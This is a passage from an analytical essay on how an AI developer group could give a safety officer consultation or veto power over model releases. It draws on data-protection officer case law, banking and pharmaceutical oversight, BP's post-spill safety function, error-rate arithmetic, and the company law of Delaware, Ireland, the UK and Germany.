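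In December 2017 the data protection authority of the state of Thuringia asked the companies to remove FC as DPO, and they did so with immediate effect. As a precaution, they dismissed him again by letter in May 2018, once the GDPR applied. FC sued to keep the post at X-FAB and won in two courts. X-FAB argued that nobody could be both DPO and chair of the works council. German law let a company remove a DPO only for "just cause", a standard taken from the rules on firing people without notice. The Federal Labour Court asked the CJEU whether EU law allowed such strong protection.

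The CJEU held that it did, even when the dismissal has nothing to do with the DPO's work. But the protection must not keep in office a DPO who lacks the necessary professional qualities, or who can no longer act independently because of a conflict of interest. Such a conflict may exist if the DPO's other duties involve determining "the objectives and methods of processing personal data", since the DPO has to review those independently. The CJEU left the German courts to decide whether chairing the works council met this test, considering all the circumstances, including how the company was organized.

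Nobody asked the CJEU whether one person could be DPO for the whole group, and it raised no objection. Its concern was the other work FC did. A group safety officer could therefore advise all five companies in the example but should not also run the product or set the launch dates. Technical work can cause the same problem. The EDPS gives the example of a part-time DPO from the IT department who has to assess systems they designed. A safety officer who helped build the filter would be in much the same position. According to Mondaq's *DPOs can wear many hats but not all*, Norway's data protection authority followed the X-FAB reasoning closely when it imposed a fine of 4 million kroner.

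### How often organizations take the advice

The best evidence on whether DPOs influence decisions is the EDPB survey. In 2023, 25 authorities jointly investigated the role. They contacted 61,962 organizations and DPOs and received 17,490 replies, 15,108 from organizations and 2,382 from DPOs. The figures here are averages of the national results, so an authority that received 10 replies counts as much as one that received 10,257.

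| Answer | Organizations | DPOs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The DPO is consulted 100% of the time | 27.9% | 20.8% |
| The DPO always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The organization follows the DPO's opinions "very well" | 60.7% | 47.3% |

The DPOs were less positive on every point, but only about 2% of them chose one of the two lowest ratings for how well the organization followed their opinions. Record-keeping was weaker. When asked whether the organization documents its reasons for rejecting the advice, 36% of respondents answered "all the time", 8% answered "never", and 26% gave no answer.

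These numbers probably make the organizations look more compliant than they are. The organizations were reporting on their own compliance, some of them to an authority that might open an investigation based on their replies. Phil Lee, a consultant quoted in IAPP's *EDPB coordinated enforcement sheds light on DPO compliance*, pointed to this incentive to answer favorably and to the many who did not reply. The survey also left respondents to decide what counted as consultation.

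A bigger problem is that managers can follow a DPO's advice without changing any decision because of it. A DPO who approves whatever managers were already planning will always have their advice followed, and so may one who has learned to recommend only what managers will accept. The survey did not count decisions that managers changed or dropped after hearing from the DPO. It did find that some DPOs lack the independence the law requires. In the median country, about 14% of respondents said that their DPO received instructions on how to do the job, and on average 17% said that nobody expected the DPO to report to top management.

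Enforcement can at least make organizations consult their DPO. Breaching Articles 37 to 39 of the GDPR can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EDPB lists eight Belgian decisions on the DPO's role between April 2020 and August 2023, covering matters such as conflicts of interest, poor support and failure to involve the DPO. Poland's authority imposed a fine in a case where the organization had left its DPO out of its data processing. Rejecting the DPO's advice does not in itself breach the GDPR, but an organization that rejects good advice may go on to break one of its other rules.

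### When a recorded refusal has force

Consultation appeals to AI developers partly for its speed, since a release can go ahead once the deadline for advice has passed. It also keeps responsibility with the managers who chose to release the model, whereas managers who need an officer's signature may start to treat safety as the officer's problem. Even an officer who only advises can be treated this way. In the EDPB survey, about 20% of respondents said that their DPO was responsible for the lawfulness of the organization's data processing, a duty that belongs to the controller.

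Managers may also be more open with an officer who can't stop them, though DPOs can't stop anything either, and most of those surveyed did not say that they always had enough information. The officer's other rights also affect openness. DPOs in EU institutions can contact the EDPS without telling their employer, which is a good safeguard but could make colleagues more careful about what they say.

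The main objections to consultation are that the advice comes late and that managers can ignore it. Once the sales team has announced a date and signed up customers, a two-week delay costs far more than it would have at the planning stage. The Irish company's release may or may not go ahead on Monday.

Suppose the officer has had the full test results for ten working days. They show that testers tried the filter only in English. The officer advises the company to wait two weeks for the same tests in Polish and Greek. The Irish chief executive refuses, and claims in a signed answer that the filter works equally well in every language. Under the group's rules, his answer goes to the parent's board on the Wednesday before the release. His claim is easy to check, so the officer has a Polish speaker send 50 forbidden requests through the filter, and 20 get past it. The chief executive now has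 to postpone the release or repeat his refusal, despite that result, to a board that can replace him, so he will probably postpone.

In a worse version, the officer gets a set of slides on Friday afternoon and replies that there are "some concerns about other languages". A product manager answers that the team has considered the feedback and is comfortable with the remaining risk. She saves both messages in the project folder, and the company releases the model on Monday. No one with the power to delay the release has read either message, and the answer contains no testable claim, but an auditor who checks only that the file contains advice and an answer will find nothing wrong. If Polish users get past the filter in March and break into networks, the record may help a regulator establish who knew about the problem, but it will do little for the victims.

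Even in the better version, the board may read the test results and still side with the chief executive, perhaps because a competitor is launching the same week. The Irish company then releases the model with the officer's objection on file. An officer who has only a right to be consulted can do nothing more inside the group to stop the release.

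## Veto: who may stop a decision, and how the stop is lifted

With a veto, the officer could keep the Irish company's model off the market on Monday even if the parent's chief executive wanted it released. The dispute would then be about what exactly the officer may stop, how long the stop lasts and who can lift it. A rule that the officer may "veto unsafe releases" does not answer these questions. A group policy alone also does not legally bind a separate company.

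### The parts of a veto

The veto rule needs to list the decisions it covers. If the list includes every change to a product, the officer may face hundreds of trivial updates a month. A short list tempts managers to avoid the veto by renaming decisions, for example by giving a model to 3,000 customers and calling it a preview instead of a release. The group can prevent this by defining a release as any step that lets people outside the group use a model, whatever the step is called. The list should also include handing over a model's weights.

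The standard of proof determines how sure the officer must be. In the Polish test, 20 of 50 forbidden requests got past the filter. If the officer has to prove that the model is unsafe, the Irish managers can reply that nobody has broken into anything yet. If the officer needs only a reasonable doubt, the 20 requests are enough. If the managers have to prove that the model is safe, the officer could have stopped the release before running the Polish test, because the managers had tested the filter only in English. The choice matters most when there is little evidence either way, which is common with a new model.

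The rule also has to cover cases where the officer doesn't respond. Treating silence as a veto delays releases whenever the officer is away, but treating it as approval gives managers a reason to submit files when the officer is likely to be away, such as the last week of December. A group could require explicit approval for a new model or a transfer of weights, and let a minor update proceed if the officer hasn't responded within ten working days.

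A stop should end when the managers meet a stated condition, for example that no more than one forbidden request in 100 gets past the filter in any language the company sells in. If the stop instead expires after 30 days whatever happens, the managers can wait it out, and if it never expires, they will spend their time appealing against it. Once they have met the condition, the officer shouldn't be able to add new ones unless new evidence has turned up.

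Who can override the veto probably matters more than anything else in the rule. If a chief executive who has promised investors a spring launch can do so, the veto is not much more than a right to be consulted. A committee of non-executive directors from the parent's board is a safer choice. It should hear the officer in person, decide by a fixed date and give written reasons. The model has to stay blocked during the appeal, because the appeal is pointless if the model has already been released.

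The record should contain the evidence the officer had, the reasons for the stop, any override and the names of the people who decided. It can be used to check the officer's judgement later, but only in part. If the board overrides a veto and the model causes no trouble, the officer may have been too cautious. If the veto stands, nobody finds out what the model would have done. An officer can therefore block too much for years without being corrected, whereas the press is likely to report a failure to stop a harmful model.

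### Halting a model that is already running

A power to halt a running model needs its own rules. Before a release, the officer relies on a forecast. Afterwards, there may be evidence from real users, such as logs of someone using the model to attack a power company. But by then customers will depend on the model, and a hospital that uses it to sort referrals would lose it without notice if the officer halted it.

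Speed also matters more once a model is in use. The parent's board can take a week to review a blocked release, because an unreleased model does no harm to outsiders. A week is far too long if someone is using the model for break-ins at two in the morning, so the engineer on night duty may need the power to halt it without asking anyone. The group can limit this power by having the halt lapse after 72 hours unless the officer confirms it. A partial halt, which switches off one function or cuts off one customer, is less disruptive and often enough.

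It also helps if people other than the officer can start a halt, because an officer who allowed a model to proceed would have to admit a mistake to stop it later.

The group can't halt a model once a customer has copied its weights, so the officer should ask for stronger evidence of safety before approving a transfer of weights than before approving a release on the group's own servers.

### Why four careful companies can be riskier than one

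In the hypothetical group, four of the five companies can release a model. Suppose that a model is unsafe, and that each company wrongly judges it safe with probability *q* and then releases it. A company correctly holds it back with probability 1 − *q*. If the companies' errors are independent, all *k* of them hold it back with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one releases it is

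1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

With *q* = 0.1, a single company releases the unsafe model 10% of the time. The chance that at least one company releases it is 19% with two companies and 34% with four. The risk rises because more companies can make the mistake, even though each is as careful as before.

If the group adds a safety officer who judges the model once, independently of the companies, the model gets out only if at least one company and the officer both misjudge it. If the officer misses 20% of unsafe models, the chance of that is 0.34 × 0.2, or about 7%. This officer is wrong twice as often as any of the companies but still prevents four out of five unsafe releases.

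*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, 1986) compares a polyarchy, in which any of several people can approve a project, with a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at every level. If each person independently approves a given project with probability *p*, two people in a polyarchy approve it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², and two in a hierarchy with probability *p*². The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. Which arrangement does better depends on how common bad projects are and how much harm they do. Four companies that can each release a model form a polyarchy, and a group veto adds a level of hierarchy.

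In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem, which they called the "unilateralist's curse". Several people with good intentions each estimate the value of an action that any one of them can take alone. If the true value is negative, the person most likely to act is the one who has overestimated it most, and that overestimate tends to be larger in larger groups. They argued that people in this position should give some weight to the others' restraint and often defer to the group. In the five-company example, if three companies have decided against a release, the joint venture's managers should take that as evidence about the model, even if they disagree with the reasons.

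The same arithmetic is a reason to limit the number of vetoes. Suppose each of the five companies has a safety officer who can block a release anywhere in the group, and each officer wrongly objects to 10% of safe models. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them blocks a given safe model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

### When everyone relies on the same tests

The 7% figure depends heavily on the errors being independent, which they won't be in a real group. The Irish company and the joint venture probably both read the American test results. If those tests miss a danger, everyone misses it, including an officer who reads the same file.

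A simple calculation shows roughly how large the problem is. It assumes that some fraction of each company's errors come from a blind spot in the shared tests, which leads all four companies and the officer to make the same error, and that the remaining errors are independent. Each company still misjudges 10% of unsafe models overall, and the officer misjudges 20%.

| Share of each company's errors that comes from the shared tests | Unsafe model released, no group check | Unsafe model released, with group check |
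| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34% | 7% |
| Half | 23% | 8% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Without the officer, the risk falls as the companies' errors overlap more, because four companies making the same mistake create no more risk than one. But the amount of risk the officer removes falls faster. When all the errors come from the same tests, the officer prevents nothing, even with a veto and a record of catching 80% of unsafe models. The officer's own tests in Polish and Greek may therefore be more useful than a broader veto.

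### What it costs to block a safe model

An officer who can stop unsafe models will also stop some safe ones. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models are unsafe. If errors are independent, the four companies release about 3.4 of these on average without a group check, and about 0.7 with the officer. Suppose also that at least one company would have released each of the 90 safe models. If the officer wrongly blocks one in ten of them, the group loses nine safe releases.

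The veto prevents 2.8 unsafe releases but blocks nine good ones, so it is worth having only if the loss from an unsafe release is more than about 3.3 times the loss from wrongly blocking a good one. If half of the companies' errors come from the shared tests, the officer prevents only about 1.6 unsafe releases, and the required ratio rises to 5.8. If all of the errors come from the shared tests, the group would be better off without the veto, whatever the ratio.

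The officer faces a slightly different question when a particular model comes up. Let *p* be the probability that this model is unsafe, given everything the officer knows. Let *L* be the loss from releasing an unsafe model, and *C* the cost of holding back a safe one. Releasing the model has an expected loss of *pL*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. The officer should block it if

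*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If blocking a safe model and releasing an unsafe one do equal harm, the officer should block only a model that is more likely than not to be unsafe. If a two-week delay costs $10 million and an unsafe release costs $990 million, the officer should block any model with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe. So the standard of proof should be quite low for severe harms, and an officer may be right to block a model that is 95% likely to be safe.

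The answer depends on whose losses go into the formula. If an unsafe release would cost the group only $90 million, because most of the harm falls on people whose networks attackers break into, the threshold based on the group's losses alone is 10%. At *p* = 5%, an officer who counts only those losses would release the model, and one who counts everybody's would block it. Outsiders can also lose from a block, for instance if the model would have helped hospitals repair their own networks, and that loss belongs in *C*. The group should specify in the officer's mandate whose losses count, because otherwise the finance department and the officer will put different losses into the same formula and get different answers.

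*C* also grows with the length of the hold. If a delay costs $5 million a week, a 20-week hold costs $100 million and the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. A suspicion that justifies two more weeks of tests may not justify five more months, unless the tests have produced more evidence of a problem.

Managers will often argue that *L* is small because a competitor already sells a model that is just as good at break-ins. If true, this is a fair argument, since *L* should include only the harm that the block would prevent. But managers can easily say this about almost any model, so the officer should ask for a comparison of the two models on the same tests.

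Nobody knows *p* or *L* very precisely, and an estimate of *L* can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. I would not expect an officer to produce a reliable figure the week before a launch, under pressure from the sales team.

 

The group can make this easier by agreeing in advance which test result counts as too dangerous for each kind of harm. It can use the formula to choose those limits, and the officer then only has to check whether a model exceeds them.

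### The head of risk in a European bank

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, writes common guidelines for banks and their supervisors. In its guidelines on internal governance, the EBA (2011) told banks that they "should consider granting a veto right" to the chief risk officer. A bank that granted one had to state in its risk policies when the officer could use it and on what kinds of proposal, such as loans, investments or limits. The policies also had to describe how to appeal a veto and how the board would be informed.

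The 2021 version omits the advice to consider a veto. A bank that grants one still has to specify its scope, the appeal procedure and the board's part in it, but the veto now covers only decisions "made at levels below the management body". The EBA's *Consultation Paper on Draft revised Guidelines on internal governance under Directive 2013/36/EU* (2025) kept this wording. The final revised guidelines came out in November 2026, and A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026) does not list the veto among the main changes. The law firm notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, though banks should make every effort to comply.

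Under the 2021 wording, the head of risk can challenge decisions by managers and the board even without a veto, and the bank must document the grounds for the objection. The bank also needs "strengthened processes" for approving a decision on which the head of risk has expressed a negative view. For example, it might send a disputed loan to a higher committee, which would make the loan harder to approve without blocking it.

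If the hypothetical AI group applied the EBA's kind of veto literally, a safety officer inside the Irish company could overrule its product managers but not its board, so the veto would not apply if the Irish directors voted for the release themselves. A group officer's veto therefore has to cover decisions by subsidiaries' boards, and only the parent's board should be exempt.

### The qualified person in a medicines company

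In the EU, a company can't sell a batch of medicine until a "qualified person" has certified it. Every holder of a manufacturing authorisation must name at least one such person, as *Will the EU Concept of the QP spread the World?* explains, and EU law sets the education and experience they need. According to GMP-Verlag's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person*, each batch must comply with the law of the country where it is certified, the medicine's marketing authorisation, and good manufacturing practice, the EU's quality rules for making medicines. The qualified person records the certification in a register that inspectors can read.

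If the qualified person doesn't sign, that counts as a refusal, and the company has no internal appeal. A chief executive can't sign instead unless she is qualified herself. She could look for a qualified person more willing to sign, but that person would have the same legal duties, and national authorities can discipline a qualified person who neglects them.

Such a strict rule doesn't bring factories to a standstill, largely because qualified persons don't do all the checking themselves. Annex 16 of the EU's manufacturing guide, whose current version took effect on April 15, 2016, lists 21 matters that qualified persons must ensure. According to *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*, they can delegate the related work and rely on the company's quality systems, as long as they have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". The system also works when production involves several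 companies. An earlier version of the annex, the European Commission's *Annex to the Guide to Good Manufacturing Practice for Medicinal Products*, already recognized that different manufacturers at different sites might carry out different stages of production.

A safety officer at an AI developer could copy only part of this. The qualified person mostly compares a batch with a specification that regulators have already approved, and does not decide whether the medicine is safe enough to sell. An AI model rarely has such a specification. The officer could certify that the Irish company is releasing the same version that the testers examined, with the filter switched on and every required test complete. But signing a register to certify this would not settle whether a 2% failure rate is acceptable, which is a separate judgment.

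The EU is replacing the underlying law. The European Parliament adopted a new medicines directive on November 25, 2026, and most of the new rules will apply 24 months after they enter into force (Loyens & Loeff, *EU Pharma Package Approved*, 2026). Until then, the existing rules apply (Arthur Cox, *EU Pharma Package*, 2026).

### BP after the Gulf of Mexico spill

On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. That September, Bob Dudley, BP's incoming chief executive, announced a new group function called Safety and Operational Risk. It had authority to intervene in all of BP's technical activities and placed its own specialists in the operating units. Its head, Mark Bly, reported directly to Dudley and had led BP's internal investigation of the accident.

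This was mainly a power to halt or correct work in progress. Work went on unless somebody intervened, so the function needed people close enough to notice a problem. Under the medicines rule, by contrast, a batch stays in the warehouse if nobody looks at it. The embedded specialists answered to the central function and not to the managers whose work they watched, which also addressed the problem that Wells Fargo's chief risk officer had.

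BP reported 74 of the most serious kind of leaks and similar accidents in 2011 and 20 in 2013. The new function may have contributed to the drop, but BP also had fewer plants that could leak, because it sold many of its facilities in those years, including the Texas City refinery, where an explosion had killed 15 people in 2005. The public figures don't separate the two effects or show how often the function stopped anything.

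BP's Safety and Operational Risk function kept its place at the top of the company for about ten years. In February 2020 a new chief executive, Bernard Looney, reorganized BP, and the head of the function left. The new leadership team had no member whose only job was safety, though BP kept safety specialists and audits, so some central oversight remained. One chief executive had given the function its rank, and a later one could change it without asking a regulator, whereas a company can't remove its qualified person by reorganizing.

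| | Bank's head of risk | Qualified person | BP's safety function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the person can stop | Decisions the bank chooses, below board level | Sale of any batch of medicine | Technical operations |
| If the person does nothing | Depends on the bank's rules | The batch stays unsold | Work continues |
| Who can override | Whoever the bank's appeal procedure names | No manager | Ultimately the chief executive |
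| What the power rests on | The bank's own policy | EU law | The chief executive's decision |

### Bottlenecks, blame and vetoes that nobody uses

Managers who oppose a veto usually complain first about delay, and they have a point. Suppose the officer's team can complete ten reviews a month on average, the reviews vary in length, and requests arrive at random. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from request to answer is 1/(10 − *n*) months, where *n* is the average number of requests a month. With five requests a month, managers wait about six days on average. With nine, they wait a month, although the team still has spare capacity. The officer will then be under pressure to skim the files, and the group may end up with both delays and poor reviews.

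The way to reduce delay is to send the officer fewer requests and hire more reviewers. Minor updates can go ahead unless the officer objects, and deputies can handle releases that resemble earlier ones. Medicines companies can certify every batch because much of the checking is done before the file reaches the qualified person. Some delay will remain, and it should be counted in *C*. For an unusual model that could cause serious harm, a month's delay may be reasonable.

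The people who build the model may also leave safety to the officer and test less. In the example of the four companies, suppose each company's error rate triples to 30% once the officer has a veto. The chance of an unsafe release is then about 15%, more than double the 7% for careful companies, but still less than half of the 34% without an officer. With a single company, the veto could increase the risk. The risk was 10% without an officer, and if the company stopped testing and released everything, it would double to 20%, the officer's own error rate.

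The EBA holds the business units and ultimately the board accountable for a decision, even though the risk function takes part in it. An AI group could apply this by having the Irish chief executive sign a statement that the model is safe before the officer sees the file. The officer would then object or not, but would never declare the model safe. This helps, but some people will still say "safety signed off on it" when something goes wrong. The officer could also return files with obvious gaps without reviewing them, so that managers lose time when testing is careless.

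The last objection is that an officer may be too afraid of the consequences to use a veto. An officer who blocks the biggest launch of the year may be right and still lose the trust of everyone they work with. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon had the authority to stop a job they considered unsafe. The well was weeks behind schedule and far over budget, and on the night of the blowout the crew carried on after misreading a pressure test that should have made them stop. Because they misread the test, fear of the consequences was not the whole explanation, but their formal right to stop work didn't prevent the blowout.

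Smaller powers are easier to use. An officer may hesitate to block a launch but be willing to hold it for five days, or to leave out one country until the filter works there. OpenAI has publicly postponed a release to run more safety tests, so a delay is possible even in a competitive market. Limits the group agreed on beforehand also help, because the officer can point to a test result instead of a personal opinion. If the board can override the veto, the officer doesn't have to be certain, since a mistaken stop may last only a few days.

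Outsiders can't easily tell whether a veto works. An officer who has blocked nothing in three years may have discouraged managers from proposing dangerous releases, or may not have dared to object to them. Counting the launches that managers changed or postponed after the officer raised a concern would help distinguish the two cases, if someone had kept a record.

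## How a group officer's decision can bind a separate company

The group safety officer works for the parent and has no automatic authority in any other company. If the officer emails the Irish company to forbid Monday's release, the email is legally a message from an employee of the company's shareholder. The Irish managers answer to their own board, which gets its powers from Irish law and the company's constitution. Unless the constitution or a contract gives the officer a say, the Irish company can release the model without breaking any rule a court would enforce.

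People in a wholly owned subsidiary will usually obey the officer anyway, because the parent can replace the directors. But replacing them may take too long to stop a launch. The sole shareholder of a Delaware corporation can usually remove the board within a day by signing a written consent. Removing a director of an Irish company normally requires 28 days' notice, unless the company's constitution gives the parent a quicker way. The officer therefore needs a power that exists before the dispute starts.

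| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule in the subsidiary's charter or articles | The company and its directors | The shareholders, by amending the document (in Delaware, together with the board) |
| Reserved matter | The subsidiary's board, which needs the shareholder's consent | The shareholder, by consenting or giving up the right |
| Contract between group companies | The companies that signed it | The same companies, by agreement |
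| Delegated authority | The managers who hold it | The board that delegated it |
| Seat on the local board | Nobody, since the officer has only one vote | Whoever can remove directors |
| Control of the model weights | Any company that needs the servers | Whoever runs the servers, or anyone with a copy of the weights |

A reserved matter usually appears in the articles or a shareholders' agreement, so the first three instruments overlap. How well each works depends on the duties the subsidiary's directors owe the parent, which differ between countries.

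### What a subsidiary's directors owe the parent

A parent company can most easily direct a subsidiary's decisions in Delaware, where many US companies incorporate. In *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp.* (1988), a pipeline company, Panhandle, was about to distribute the shares of its oil and gas subsidiary, Anadarko, to Panhandle's own shareholders. The day before the distribution, Anadarko's directors voted three to two for contract changes that favored Panhandle, although Anadarko's general counsel had warned that this would breach a duty to the future shareholders. Anadarko later sued and lost. The Delaware Supreme Court held that until the shares changed hands, the directors only had to manage Anadarko in the best interests of Panhandle and Panhandle's shareholders.

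The directors of the US operating company can therefore hold back a model because the parent wants them to, even if their own company loses sales. A 2006 decision about the insurance group Trenwick confirmed this for solvent subsidiaries. According to the decision, as quoted in WilmerHale's *Delaware Court of Chancery Decision Signals Greater Protection for Business Judgment* (2006), such companies are "expected to operate for the benefit of their parent corporations". The Delaware Supreme Court (2007) affirmed the decision. The law firm Morris James reads it as protecting directors who follow the parent's instructions, at least if these are not "blatantly improper". Insolvency is another limit. Salazar's *Trenwick America* (2006) describes a bankruptcy court's ruling that directors of an insolvent subsidiary owe duties to its creditors and to the subsidiary itself.

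Directors of an Irish company owe their duties to that company alone, under section 227 of Ireland's *Companies Act 2014*. Section 228 forbids them to agree to restrict their independent judgment unless the company's constitution expressly permits it, the shareholders approve it by resolution, or the directors believe in good faith that a particular transaction is in the company's interests and commit themselves to acting in a certain way to achieve it. A licence for a new model could fit the third exception if the US company will grant it only on condition that the Irish company obeys a safety stop. Permission in the constitution is the safest of the three, because directors must follow the constitution anyway.

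UK law is similar. Under section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a director must exercise independent judgment, but may follow the company's constitution or an agreement that the company has properly made. The official notes on the Act describe the duty as a ban on directors subordinating their powers to the will of others. The law firm RPC explains in *Oscars 2026* that directors may rely on advice if they decide for themselves whether to follow it, but must not just give in to pressure from shareholders. A board that adopts the group officer's view after reading the test results is in a strong legal position. The directors have a weaker defence if the minutes show only that head office refused.

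The parent can also give orders as a shareholder. By default in Ireland, and under the UK's standard articles, shareholders can direct the board by special resolution, which takes 75% of the votes. A sole shareholder can pass one in writing the same day.

An officer who regularly tells the Irish directors what to do risks personally taking on a director's legal duties. Irish law extends these duties to people who were never appointed but act as directors or influence the board's decisions, according to the accountancy firm Grant Thornton (2015). The statutory test for such a "shadow director" is whether the board is accustomed to following that person's instructions. An officer who blocks two releases a year is much less likely to meet this test than one who also approves the Irish company's hiring and prices.

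In Germany, a parent's power to instruct a subsidiary depends on the subsidiary's legal form. Shareholders can instruct the managing directors of a GmbH, the usual form for a private company. The management board of an AG, or stock corporation, runs the company on its own responsibility, so it does not have to follow the parent's instructions unless the two companies have signed a control agreement. Under such an agreement, section 308 of the Stock Corporation Act lets the parent give binding instructions, even ones that harm the AG, if they serve the interests of the parent or the group. In return, the parent must cover the AG's annual losses.

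Without a control agreement, section 311 forbids the parent to use its influence to make the AG act to the AG's disadvantage unless the parent compensates it. If the officer persuades a German AG to cancel a profitable launch, the parent may owe the AG compensation. It would owe nothing if a careful board of an independent company would also have held the model back, so the officer's test results could affect whether the parent has to pay.

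### Approval rights in a charter or a contract

A parent may want to give its safety officer the right to approve releases by a Delaware subsidiary. Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. But for decades lawyers wrote approval rights into separate agreements with shareholders, which are easier to draft and change than a charter.

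Laster (2024), a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, held in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* that one such agreement gave a founder too much control over the board. Ken Moelis, who founded the investment bank, signed the agreement in 2014, the day before its shares began trading. The board needed his written consent for 18 kinds of decision, including the annual budget, most large debts and a change of the company's name. The company argued that Moelis had only vetoes and that the board was otherwise free. Laster replied that someone who can block virtually everything a board does is managing the company. He did not decide whether a shorter list would have been lawful, so a veto covering only unsafe releases might have been upheld.

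He also noted that Moelis could lawfully have had most of these rights through the charter or a special class of stock consisting of a single "golden share". Delaware had allowed a similar arrangement since *Lehrman v. Cohen*, in which Herrmann (1966) upheld one at the grocery company Giant Food, where two families each elected two directors. To prevent deadlock, the families amended the charter to create one share, with a par value of $10, whose holder elected a fifth. The shareholders could create this tie-breaking power through the charter, even though the directors could not have delegated it themselves.

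The history of that share also shows how its holder might benefit personally. The company's lawyer, Joseph Danzansky, held it for 14 years without having to break a tie. Then in October 1964 the board elected him president by three votes to two, over the objections of one family's directors, and the shareholders voted to give him a 15-year employment contract. A group that issues a safety share should probably limit its vote to releases and transfers of weights, not appointments or pay.

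The charter itself has to contain the rule. In another 2024 case, a Delaware court rejected a charter that referred to a private agreement instead of stating the rule.

Delaware's legislature responded to the Moelis decision within months by adding section 122(18) to the Delaware Code. A corporation can now agree with a current or future stockholder that it will not take specified actions without the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies". That seems broad enough for the parent and the US operating company to name the group safety officer, or a committee of the parent's board, in a contract. OpenAI has an approval contract of roughly this kind. Such a contract cannot contradict the subsidiary's charter or contain anything that Delaware law would forbid in a charter.

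The stockholder must also sign "in its or their capacity as such", so the parent should be a party to the contract even if a sister company supplies the model. Courts may consider how a contract functions rather than what it is called. According to Morgan Lewis' *Delaware Applies Moelis Amendment to Enforce Forum Selection in Stockholder Employment Agreement* (2026), one court applied the new section to a chief executive's employment agreement because the agreement functioned as a governance agreement with him as a controlling and prospective stockholder.

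In January 2026 the state's Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling on narrow grounds. Potter Anderson's *W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* explains that the court held the agreement was at most voidable, since a charter could have achieved the same thing lawfully. The plaintiff had sued almost nine years after the signing, so the claim was too late under the three-year limit. The court did not decide whether the 18 approval rights were valid, and it did not use the new section 122(18) in its reasoning, because the legislature had exempted pending cases. A group drafting a contract now can rely on that section, so the remaining doubt matters little to it.

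Both the charter and the contract have a bigger weakness. The parent controls the subsidiary, so the two companies can amend either document whenever the parent's chief executive wants. The documents protect the officer against the US company's managers, but not against the officer's own boss. To fix that, the parent needs its own rule, for example that only its non-executive directors can agree to change the approval right.

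### Delegation, board seats and the off switch

A subsidiary's board can also give its chief executive the power to release models, on condition that the group officer consents. This takes one board resolution and no negotiation between lawyers. But the board can withdraw the delegation or approve the release itself, so the officer's veto is limited in much the same way as that of a bank's head of risk under the European guidelines.

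Delaware law limits delegation in two ways. Authority that a board gives to an officer remains subject to section 141(a) of the Delaware Code, and only directors can sit on a board committee, so a group committee of engineers and lawyers cannot exercise the subsidiary board's powers, though it can still advise. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on advice from the corporation's officers, or from outsiders whom the corporation chose with reasonable care and whom the directors reasonably believe to be competent. This protection gives cautious directors a good reason to ask for the group officer's opinion.

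A seat on the local board would give the officer access to board papers and one vote, but also duties to that company. In *Levien v. Sinclair Oil Corporation*, a Delaware court said that a director of both a parent and its subsidiary owes "the same duty of good management to both". If the company has outside shareholders, the officer might learn things on the local board that they could not freely pass on to the parent. A separate right to information is often better, because it does not require the officer to serve two companies.

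A group officer with technical control can cut off a subsidiary's access without holding any position in the subsidiary. But doing so can be unlawful, as the South Korean game publisher Krafton found.

Krafton bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million, plus up to $250 million that depended on later results. It agreed by contract to leave operational control with the studio's founders and to dismiss them only for serious misconduct. *Control Issues* (Magid, Bariso and Mo, 2026) recounts how Krafton began locking the studio out of its publishing platform before the launch of a new game, and dismissed the founders in mid-2025. In March 2026 a Delaware court held Krafton to the contract, even though it owned the studio and controlled its board and platform access, and reinstated the chief executive. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the court ordered Krafton to restore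 his access to the platform at once and declared the studio board's resolution taking control ineffective where it infringed on his rights.

Krafton's motive was money, and a court might have more sympathy for a parent company that cuts off access to a dangerous model. It is safer to include a right to suspend access in the licence from the start, and to put the same clause in contracts with customers. Otherwise a safety stop could put the Irish company in breach of its contract with the hospital that uses the model.

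### Joint ventures with outside shareholders

The parent owns 51% of the joint venture, which is enough for most ordinary votes but not for a special resolution in Ireland or the UK. A German control agreement needs three quarters of the share capital represented at the meeting, so the parent would need the partner's support. The partner will usually have a right to appoint some directors, and the parent cannot remove them. In an Irish venture, the parent's nominees on the board may take the parent's interests into account, but they must still act in good faith in what they believe are the venture's interests.

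In Delaware, a subsidiary's directors may no longer simply serve the parent once the subsidiary has other shareholders. WilmerHale notes that the parent itself owes the subsidiary a fiduciary duty only when there is a minority stockholder. These limits apply even if the parent owns a very large majority. ARCO owned 80.1% of ARCO Chemical when a minority shareholder sued over the sale of ARCO Chemical. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed, partly because the subsidiary's board had allegedly left it to ARCO to start, negotiate and approve the sale.

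If the group officer blocks the joint venture's release while the US operating company sells the same model to customers in the same country, the partner can argue that safety is a pretext and that the parent is keeping the business for itself. In *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a parent must prove its conduct was fair if it took something for itself at the minority shareholders' expense. Applying one standard across the group is good safety practice and also makes the partner's claim much weaker. If the officer stops the model in all five companies on the same test results, the parent gains nothing that the partner doesn't.

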